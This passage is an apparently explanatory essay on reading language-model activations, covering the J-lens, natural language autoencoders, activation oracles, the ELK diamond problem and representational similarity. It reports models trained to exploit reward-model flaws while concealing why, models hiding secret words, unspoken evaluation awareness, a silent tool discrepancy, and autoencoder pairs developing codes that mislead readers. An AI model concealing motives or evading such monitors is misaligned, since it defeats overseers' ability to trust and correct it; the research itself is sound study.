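The averaging matters because a Jacobian from one text mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with the concept's use in that text. Suppose pushing an activation in some direction raises the score for "France" by 2 in each of ten texts, and also raises the score for "Paris" by 6, but only in the one that asks for a capital. In that text alone, the direction looks more like "Paris" than "France", but over all ten texts the average increase is 2 for "France" and 0.6 for "Paris". As *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains, a small push in the averaged direction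 for a token is also the one that raises that token's average score across contexts fastest.

The tuned lens, an older refinement of the logit lens, trains a separate map at each layer to predict the model's final output. It predicts that output better than the J-lens, but this makes it less useful for finding intermediate steps. In one question, the model went from the planet Mars to the colour red. The J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn, whereas the tuned lens showed "red" from about 38% of the way through the network. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt, each with a known intermediate step that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these steps best on all six, though it was only modestly better than the logit lens on two of them.

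### The J-space

The J-lens assigns every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so enough of these directions could be combined to rebuild almost any activation, including a meaningless one. Gurnee and colleagues found that only about 25 of them are active above chance at a typical position in the middle layers. They therefore define the J-space as all sums of at most k directions in positive amounts, with k usually no more than 25. For example, if activations had two dimensions, the vocabulary had three tokens and k were 1, the J-space would be three rays from the origin. An activation between the rays would have a J-space component, which is the nearest point on a ray, and a remainder.

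The lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's output, so their connection to output is expected. It is less obvious whether the model also uses them for work that doesn't appear in its output. Gurnee and colleagues took their tests from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many processes at once, including speech and deliberate reasoning. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

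To test whether a model can report what the lens shows, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer, and the model answered "Soccer". The researchers then swapped the activation's coordinates along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, so that coordinates of 5 and 1, for example, would become 1 and 5, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model now answered "Rugby".

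To check whether any direction connected with rugby would have done the same, the researchers built another representation of each concept without using the lens. They recorded the model's activation after "Tell me about" and the concept's name, then subtracted the average for a hundred other concepts. They split this representation into its J-space component and the remainder, and scaled both to the same strength. Swapping the J-space components brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders. The J-space component had accounted for only 6–7% of the original representation's variance.

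In the test of control, the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. "Orange" topped the list at several layers, although the model wrote nothing about fruit. When it had to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared and then, at later layers, "seven". These examples overstate the model's control, because mentioning a concept in the prompt put it into the J-space almost as often as telling the model to focus on it. Calling the concept irrelevant to the task made it appear much less often than mentioning it alone did, which is better evidence that the model can suppress a concept.

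Gurnee and colleagues tested reasoning with questions that have an unstated middle step. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model had "spider" in its J-space and answered 8. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the middle step produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answers. This suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed the 8, and that the effect doesn't arise simply because the direction for "spider" contains a little of the direction for "8".

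A model can also use one direction for several purposes. Swapping the "France" direction for the "China" one changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred where the original concept had been weak in the J-space before the swap.

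These exchanges are much better evidence for a translation than a list of words, because a state might promote the word "spider" for many reasons. If the state is present because the text implies a spider, and replacing it makes the later layers produce facts about ants, then both its causes and its effects fit the word. Success in 70% of trials leaves little doubt that the method can work, though it leaves some doubt about particular cases.

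### Removing the J-space

To learn which abilities depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for tokens the model was about to produce, to avoid directly damaging its output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes this as deleting the J-space entirely, which slightly overstates it, since a typical position has about 25 active directions.

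Even after the heaviest removal, Sonnet 4.5 was about as good as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text is positive or negative, recognising ungrammatical sentences and finding answers in a passage. Its ability to reason through an unspoken step fell almost to zero. It did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets. It coped better with mathematical word problems if it could write out its working, probably because written steps don't have to stay in the J-space.

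A more precise experiment showed that one piece of information can be used in both ways. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked for the passage's language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. Something else in the network must have determined which language it wrote in.

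### What lies outside

The variance of a set of activations is their average squared distance from the average activation. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space accounts for at most 10% of this variance at any layer they measured, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would capture. *J-Space* points out that this percentage is neither the share of the model's dimensions that the J-space takes up nor a direct measure of information. A small share of the variance can also be a misleading guide to a component's importance. In the experiments on report, a component with 6–7% of the variance produced nearly all of the effect.

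The other nine tenths may still be translatable. In one experiment, the model continued passages whose lines all broke at about the same width. It broke its own lines in the right places, so it must have been using the line length, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and it answered 46. Exchanging the forties for the sixties changed this answer to 65 but had no effect on the line breaks. In both cases the model was using something English can express, "the number of characters in the line", but the lens couldn't find it in the first case.

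So whether a piece of information is in the J-space depends on how the model is using it as well as on what the information is. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space with the features of a sparse autoencoder and found that the features outside the J-space mostly concerned syntax and low-level bookkeeping, for which people often have technical terms. Some of the rest may still be untranslatable, but we can't estimate how much from the 10% figure.

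The lens also tells us very little about the first third or so of the network, where its lists are mostly noise. Perhaps the early layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or perhaps they hold it in a form that a single average map can't read. Even in the middle layers, the researchers couldn't make sense of some lists. They don't know whether these come from noise, from concepts without one-word names or from real content they failed to recognise.

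### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens can name only what a single token names. In a test where the model could blackmail an executive, it listed "black", and a reader had to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues offer two extensions. For the template lens, they had Claude write passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words and stop just before it. They then calculated a direction for each word from the average activation at the ends of its passages:

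t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

In this formula, μ_w is the average for the word, μ is the average for all the words, and Σ describes how the entries of the activation vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ, which a small λ keeps stable, gives less weight to patterns that are common in all the passages. The template lens found "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. Replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the nationality the model gave for the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But the template lens sometimes shows the answer too early, as the tuned lens does, and somebody has to choose its vocabulary beforehand.

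The oracle lens removes that last restriction by training a model to propose phrases whose directions together rebuild the activation. In the blackmail test, it produced "expose his affair and" at an ordinary word in an email's sign-off. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a simpler method, which derives a direction for each candidate phrase from its text and compares these directions with the activation.

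Even with longer names, a list of concepts leaves out how they are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might belong to a thought about how many legs spiders have, or to one about eight spiders. So even an accurate list is not yet a thought log of the kind Chalmers proposes.

### From an activation to a text and back

Natural language autoencoders produce sentences, which can express such relations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the subject model. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. The idea is that a text with enough information to rebuild the activation should be informative about it.

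In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 reads the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and must write a second line that rhymes. The researchers record its activation h at the line break, multiply it by a constant, and insert it into a fixed prompt for the verbalizer, where a token's embedding would normally go. The rest of the prompt asks for an explanation of the activation in four or five snippets of text. The verbalizer doesn't see the couplet. Its text z describes playful verse about an animal that grabs a carrot, and suggests several times that the rhyme will end in "rabbit". It also mentions things that weren't in Claude's prompt, so it needs checking.

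The reconstructor now receives the text z, but not h or the couplet. It has only the layers up to the one h came from, plus a final calculation learned in training. This calculation converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token of the text into ĥ, a guess at h. The closer ĥ is to h, the higher the text scores.

In symbols, training makes the average squared error

L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

as small as possible. The two parts learn in different ways. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, adjusting its weights so that its guesses for the current texts move closer to the right activations. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries out texts and receives a reward for each. In the versions for open models, it writes several texts for the same activation, and training makes those that led to smaller errors more likely in future.

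Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report how much of an activation the reconstructor recovers from the text as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the error divided by the total variance. If the total variance is 10 and the error is 3, the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. A perfect reconstructor would score 1, and one that ignored the text and always guessed the average activation would score 0, because its error would equal the total variance.

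This objective doesn't require the text to be readable. In some early runs, the verbalizer's text became garbled while its score rose. The researchers therefore start by training both parts on summaries of ordinary texts, written by another Claude model that was told to imagine what a language model would be attending to. They also penalise the verbalizer for straying too far from its starting point. Training on the summaries alone brings the score to about 0.3–0.4, and the main training raises it to 0.6–0.8. This takes a lot of computing. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, raising the score from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

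A text that scores 0.7 may translate less than 70% of the activation, because the reconstructor is also a language model. Given a rough summary of the couplet, it may produce a similar activation through its own processing, including many details that the text never mentions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a text can give enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. Such a text would designate the activation without translating it. Results from a similar system, developed independently by a researcher named Chalnev, support this argument. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the system's texts picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but that simple probes classified the same activations better than the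 texts did.

### Whether the texts are informative

Because the score can't settle this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the texts on five tasks where they knew some of the information the activations should contain. For example, when the context allowed the model to infer a user's gender or occupation, they checked whether the text mentioned it. Performance rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, the texts for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. These results show that training makes the texts more informative, but they don't show that the texts are the only way to get this information, since a language model that could read the original input would probably do well on all five tasks.

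Interventions give stronger evidence. In the couplet, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the verbalizer's text and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". But this worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

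The edit may have just made the word "mouse" more likely everywhere. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after giving it a system prompt (background instructions that come before the conversation) with a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and pushed the activation accordingly, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random push. Since the edit didn't mention odd or even numbers, it apparently changed which ones the model interpreted the formula as favouring. However, the setting is artificial, and small changes to the prompt alter the model's behaviour.

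The most practical test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 such flaws. As a result, it added chocolate to recipes and had dozens of other odd habits, but it concealed the reason. An AI agent investigated the model and succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting these flaws. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data succeeded in 12–15% of attempts. Without one, agents succeeded in less than 3%, even with other tools for looking inside the model.

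This is a clear improvement on a hard task, but it is less clear evidence that the texts translate activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained what the invented documents had taught, and it could have supplied the explanation itself after a hint from the activation. That might not matter to an auditor, since the knowledge is in the model either way, but it matters a great deal to an interpreter who wants to know what one particular activation represents. The texts also varied by layer. Those from autoencoders for a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those for a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits.

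### Asking questions about an activation

A verbalizer decides for itself what to mention. An interpreter with a specific question may prefer LatentQA, an approach that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, in which a language model learns to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle receives a question in words together with one or more activations v, which the researchers add to its own activations h at placeholder tokens:

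h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The formula gives the added part the same length as h, so that activations from different sources have a similar influence. The oracle trained on about a million examples from three kinds of task with known answers. It answered questions about a model's instructions (for instance, what tone the model had been told to adopt), answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicted the words before or after the point where the activations came from.

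Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models with secrets. Twenty of these models had learned to play the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. The oracle's training had included no activations from specially altered models. On another kind of secret, hidden instructions in a coded form, the lead was smaller, 59% against 52%. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, recovered most of the Taboo models' secret words by giving verbalizers the difference between each altered model's activations and the original model's.

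A question suggests an answer, so an oracle asked whether a model represents the user as Russian can guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by ten percentage points. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) uses the term "text inversion" for a related problem, in which an oracle may infer the surrounding text from the activation and then answer from that text, much as a person could without looking inside the model. Its answer can be true even if the model never represented the property in question.

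An interpreter also has to think of the right question. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The verbalizer's texts kept referring to Russian long before the model wrote any, and in one case before the message mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English and left the answers in the original language. They later found such examples. It is hard to think of a question about the activations that would have led them to this explanation.

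### What the methods cannot output

Each method limits what its output can be, whatever the activation. A J-lens list contains only tokens from the model's vocabulary, and some token always ranks highest, even when the activation is noise. An oracle answers the question it receives. A verbalizer can combine words freely, so it can describe a concept that has no name, but it must use fewer than 500 tokens. None of these outputs is a diagram of how the network computed the activation. A verbalizer's text might describe that computation, but the verbalizer receives only one activation from one layer, so it has little to base the description on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a particular statement in the text.

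The two main methods measure how much they leave out, as a remainder for the J-space and an error for an autoencoder. But if the score is 0.7, the missing 0.3 could be noise, information that the verbalizer hasn't learned to express, or content that English can't express, and the score doesn't distinguish between these. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the possibility of unverbalizable information seriously, and mention that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it.

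The score also depends on size, which is a poor guide to importance. Suppose the J-space accounts for 1 unit of a total variance of 10, and an autoencoder leaves an error of 3. The autoencoder could miss the whole J-space, on which the model's unspoken reasoning depends, and still score 0.7. The couplet shows that verbalizers do pick up such content in practice, but the training objective only weakly rewards this, and would reward it even less for a small quantity like D.

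An interpreter can get around this by giving either method the direction for D on its own. The J-lens would list the words that D makes more likely, perhaps "but", "instead" and "actually". These words would show how D affects the model's output, which may differ from what D represents. A verbalizer might well write "violated expectation". That phrase fails as a translation of D, but a reader couldn't tell this from the text alone.

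## How to check a translation of activations

People who read Russian can check a translated Russian novel against the original, but nobody can read an activation that way. A verbalizer's paragraph about D could be fluent and plausible but wrong, and its readers would have no reason to suspect it. They need an indirect check. Rewarding answers that people judge to be correct is the most obvious one, but a thought experiment from 2021 illustrates why it may not work.

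### The guarded diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, receives a camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video would look good to people. Some of these plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or involve tampering with the camera, while the video still looks fine. But the predictor's internal states must reflect the trick somehow, since otherwise it couldn't have predicted the video.

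A natural remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in harder cases.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. They suppose that the predictor and the human each model the world with a Bayes net, a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The direct translator computes the human's variables from the predictor's. For example, if the predictor has a variable for what is at each position (x, y, z), the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the building. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

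When people can tell what happened, their belief is true, so the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer. If people label 10,000 cases correctly, both reporters get all 10,000 right, and their scores give no reason to prefer either. If people get 20 labels wrong, the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and gets a perfect score, while the direct translator's 20 correct answers are marked wrong. Correct labels would favor the translator only in cases where a trick would fool people, and nobody can supply correct labels for those cases.

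Better labels help only up to a point. Someone could stage tricks in the building and label the cases knowing what they had done. This would expose a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an ideal observer who considers every trick a human could think of. That reporter would still miss a trick based on physics no human knows. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest proposal that uses pairs of worlds which look identical on camera, though the diamond is safe in only one. A human simulator must give the same answers about both, so different answers would show that a reporter uses something besides the video, though not necessarily whether the diamond is there.

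Designers could also penalise complicated reporters, which would count against the human simulator because it has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the direct translator becomes more complicated the more the predictor's categories differ from ours. If the predictor tracks atoms or fields, the number of people in a room may be a very long function of its variables, and the simulator could be simpler than the translator. Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches, where the predictor's categories are neither finer nor coarser versions of ours. Even a person who could inspect the predictor's whole Bayes net might not find the diamond in it.

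Unlike Quine's rival manuals, the two reporters disagree about a plain fact, because Christiano and colleagues consider only questions with unambiguous answers. They also start from a category we already have, "diamond", and look for what corresponds to it in the machine. The problem with D is the reverse, since it is in the machine but we have no category for it. Even a perfect direct translator could therefore answer every question we knew how to ask without ever mentioning D.

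Natural language autoencoders have a similar problem. Their verbalizers are first trained to imitate another model's guesses, so a verbalizer could learn to write what a reader would expect. It might call D "violated expectation" because that is a natural way to describe a deceptive cadence. The later training is more promising here than human approval because it scores the text against the activation itself.

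### Rebuilding the activation

Šekrst and Geld give an example of how a false text could still score well. Suppose a text describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about the words. If so, deleting the part about bad news doesn't change the score, and replacing it with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class lowers the score only as much as the new wording shifts the reconstruction.

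The score can also fail to reward true information. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show this for activations scaled to length one. If μ is the average of the activations compatible with a text, the lowest expected squared error that any reconstructor can reach is

2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose four activations, pointing right, left, up and down, are equally likely. Their average is zero, so the lowest error is 2. A text that correctly describes the activation as horizontal rules out up and down, but right and left also average to zero, so the lowest error is still 2. For example, if the reconstructor guesses "right", its error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half. Lek and colleagues therefore built a version in which the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise.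 If the noisy copy lies between right and up, knowing that the answer is horizontal helps.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tests how much the score depends on particular claims. Dingeto took texts from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed one claim at a time to a false alternative. The original texts scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only about 2% of the 1,517 changes lowered the score by more than 0.05, and 4.2% lowered it by more than 0.02. The score stayed high when Dingeto paraphrased the texts but fell sharply when the content words were masked, which suggests that it depends mostly on the general topic.

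The 2% is a lower bound, because the test is insensitive. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, a similar procedure detected that topic only 28% of the time. A claim that doesn't affect the score may still be true. But someone who sees a high score next to a paragraph is likely to take it as support for every sentence, and for this autoencoder it supports very few of the details.

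### Invented details

Many of the details are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model split the texts for Opus 4.6 into claims about the input and check each one. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations, and false claims were usually still related to the input. For example, the verbalizer's text for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

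Lek and colleagues measured how informative such texts are and how often they are wrong. They gave one judge, a language model, only the text and asked it questions about the input, such as its topic or tense. A second judge also saw the input and checked every claim in the text against it. For the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, the first judge answered 79–86% of the questions correctly and picked the true continuation of the input from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. But the second judge found that the input contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims.

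One example shows how a text can be informative and mostly false. The input stated that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalizer's text correctly described a sentence giving somebody's actual full name, but offered the wrong names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

These percentages measure whether the verbalizer's claims agree with the input, not whether they are true of the activation. The claim that Claude was going to rhyme with "rabbit" had no support in the line of verse Claude had read, but the experiments suggest that it was correct. So some of the 76–93% may be true claims about what the model had inferred or planned. The wrong names are still errors, and a reader can't easily tell the two kinds of claim apart.

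More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models by the same method, unsupported claims and writing defects became more common as reconstruction improved. An index combining the two correlated with the reconstruction score at 0.78 to 0.96. Their version with the noisy copy limited this increase while keeping much of the gain in useful information.

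Lek and colleagues also describe an independent study of how much these systems depend on the summaries used at the start of training. Autoencoders with different starting points rebuilt activations about equally well, although their texts differed in plausibility. With the normal starting point, the texts became less plausible during training. This closely resembles the diamond case, since two verbalizers can score nearly the same even though one describes the input much worse.

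### Information hidden in the wording

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a code. If "mirror" in the text reliably led the reconstructor to the activation for "knife", the pair would score well but mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden information by paraphrasing texts, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. These changes lowered the score only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Rewriting the texts to remove contradictions, or cutting them to two or three sentences, lowered the score much more, but these edits also remove ordinary information.

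That is good evidence against codes in spelling, punctuation or word order. It is weaker evidence against a code that uses ordinary words for the wrong things. Such a code can survive a careful paraphrase or a translation into French, because both keep the ordinary meaning of a word like "mirror".

Dingeto tested for such codes using short stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so a program could check every claim exactly. In all five standard training runs, the pair of models developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the pair's texts. The share of coded claims that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims continued to matter. If the new reconstructor had simply been worse, the true claims should have mattered less too.

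The result shows that the standard training can produce codes without anyone intending it, and that exchanging the reconstructor is a better test for them than paraphrasing. It doesn't show that Anthropic's autoencoders contain codes, because the models tested were small and had very limited vocabularies, and a code is easier to develop when there are only a few words to rearrange.

### Editing the text and observing the model

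Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried a stricter version of the edit that pushed Claude's rhyme from "rabbit" towards "mouse". They replaced the activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in the older Haiku 3.5, for which they used an autoencoder on the layer where earlier research had located the planning. An edit can therefore fail because the text is wrong, the reconstruction is inaccurate, or the model does the relevant computation in another layer.

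A successful edit is also ambiguous, because the reconstructor can turn almost any sentence into an activation. The "mouse" direction might change the rhyme even if the original activation contained no plan about rabbits. Researchers could control for this by making similar edits to claims they know are invented. If those edits changed the model's behaviour in the same way, the rabbit result would be much weaker evidence that the text was true.

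Šekrst and Geld raise a related doubt about the experiment in which changing "reward" to "penalty" made Claude give odd numbers. The edit may have corrected a belief about which answers earn a reward. But the added direction may have worked like a new instruction that even numbers carry a penalty, or the original state may have been only a disposition to produce even numbers. All three would lead to the same result, so the edit shows that the state affects the choice but not which description of the state's content is correct.

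### Comparing with an independent method

Another check is whether a different method leads to the same conclusion. In one test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The verbalizer's texts suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and was using that answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Claude was still reading the problem, and they contributed more to the answer than the tool's result did.

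This agreement is convincing because the graph could easily have shown something else. Agreement is less informative when the second method is vague. For example, the texts generally agreed well with the features of a sparse autoencoder but were often more specific, so the agreement supports the texts' themes more than their details.

The comparison is harder when nobody can observe what the text describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 believes it is being tested when it doesn't say so. They read the verbalizer's texts for 50 tokens of each response and flagged the response if any text referred to an evaluation. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. The share of flagged responses rose when they pushed the activations towards a direction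 associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed them away from it. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the share or left it unchanged.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they point out that a state representing artificial prompts, or the typical format of a benchmark, would respond to the same manipulations. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need prompts whose format doesn't match their purpose, such as a real user's question laid out like an exam or a test that looks like casual conversation.

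Dingeto instead makes the comparison easier by changing the subject system. He trained a small model, Pythia-160M, so that a probe could read from its activations whether chosen words had occurred in the text. The probe then ranked a true claim about these words above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% for a model without this training. He also edited the texts to include a lie while keeping the reconstruction score as high as possible. This removed about 87% of the penalty for lying, but the probe still ranked true claims above the lies 95% of the time. On a model without the training, the probe did no better than chance. The method only covers content that somebody chose in advance, so it can't help with D.

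### Tests with known answers

The best evidence that verbalizers can translate comes from models with planted secrets. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of each of four open models to play Taboo, with "moon", "ship" or "snow" as the secret word. They then used the verbalizers that Anthropic had trained on the original models, so the verbalizers had never learned the secrets.

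The researchers asked each of the three versions of a model for its secret word, using prompts that contained none of the words. At positions where the text was the same for all three, the verbalizer named the right word 12–25% of the time and another version's word at most 2.8% of the time. A verbalizer that only inferred the surrounding text would have given the same answers for all three versions, so this one must have got the word from the activations. This test avoids the main doubt about the audit of Haiku 3.5, where the verbalizer might already have known the secret.

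The test covers an easy case, since each secret was a common English word that the model was very likely to represent. Even so, the verbalizer failed to name the secret at three quarters or more of these positions, so an auditor shouldn't conclude from a few texts that a model has no secret.

### Content and usefulness

We might also check a text by testing whether it helps people predict what the model will do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?*, using behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B misread the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". An AI agent had to predict whether edits like this one would change the model's behaviour. It could see the conversation, and in some conditions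 it could also use a natural language autoencoder, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder.

None of the three tools improved its predictions, even with different agents and better instructions. The tools' output usually described both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Among the edits that did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's texts explicitly identified the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

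The texts may still be true. A text could correctly describe an activation as representing a range of numbers without helping anyone predict the effect of renaming a parameter, especially if the conversation already makes the topic obvious. In the audit of Haiku 3.5, the texts helped agents find the hidden motive, but this doesn't show that the texts were true, because a false text can also help by making an investigator look in the right place. Success at prediction or auditing is therefore evidence that the texts are useful, but it supports a claim about an activation's content only if that claim was needed for the success.

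Planted secrets give direct evidence about content, as do edits and independent comparisons when they rule out the most plausible rival descriptions. A reconstruction score is only weak evidence about content, because it mainly shows that the text picks out the right activation. To check "violated expectation" as a translation of D, an interpreter should look for cases where the phrase applies but D does not rise, such as the punchline of a joke, and then see whether the verbalizer still writes the phrase when given D's direction or the activation from the joke. This can show that a proposed translation is wrong. A test with a known answer cannot confirm a translation of D, because whoever sets the test would first have to be able to state D's content.

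## Matching two systems by structure or use

An interpreter who has no words for D can still ask whether another system has a state with the same content. The interpreter doesn't have to name anything in either system, because a state's relations to the states around it may be enough to identify it.

Suppose one system has three states, a, b and c. The distances between their activations are 2 from a to b, 3 from b to c and 4 from a to c. In another system, the distances are 4 from x to y, 2 from y to z and 3 from x to z. Only one way of pairing the states preserves the distances. Both a and y are at distances 2 and 4 from the other states in their system, so a pairs with y. Likewise, b pairs with z and c with x. This method works even if one system has a hundred neurons and the other a thousand, or if nobody knows what any of the six states is about.

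If all the distances are 3 instead, any state of the first system can go with any state of the second, which gives 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 equally good pairings. Adding states usually reduces this number. For example, a fourth state at distances of 2, 3 and 4 from the others would again leave only one pairing. Matching by structure therefore works best when a system has many unevenly arranged states.

### Concepts as positions in a space

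In 1989 the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that nearness in a network's activation space captures similarity of meaning. On this view, a concept is a position in the space, and its meaning depends on its distance from other concepts. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this doesn't let us compare concepts between two minds. Two concepts can occupy similar positions only if they are in the same space, and two spaces are the same only if their dimensions mean the same things. To find out whether they do, we would have to compare meanings, which is the problem we started with. Networks with different numbers of neurons also have activation spaces with different numbers of dimensions.

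Laakso and Cottrell (1998) argued in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (a conference paper they expanded in 2000) that we can compare networks whose dimensions don't match by using distances instead of coordinates. They show both networks the same m inputs and, within each network, measure the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs. This gives two lists of m(m − 1)/2 distances, and the correlation between the lists measures how similar the two arrangements are. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly stretching either space doesn't change the correlation.

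They tried this on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the light measurements in four formats, which stood in for the senses of four species. Correlations between networks with the same format but different random starting weights were above 0.87. Correlations across three of the formats were above 0.8, and they were somewhat lower for the fourth, which gave each sample only a serial number.

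Some of this agreement was present before training, since distances in two of the formats were already almost perfectly correlated. Distances in a third format initially correlated at about 0.6 with those in the other two, so learning did bring those networks closer together. But all the networks learned the same five labels. Two networks that both keep the reds together and far from the blues will correlate well, even if they arrange the various reds quite differently.

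The experiment answers the objection about dimensions, but Fodor and Lepore (1999) also argued, in a later reply to Churchland titled *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, that similarity of meaning can't replace sameness of meaning. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false of a comatose Nixon. A landscape with a hungry tiger in it may look very much like the same landscape without one, and an animal needs a mind largely to tell such cases apart. Similar things are always similar in some respect, and which respect it is can matter.

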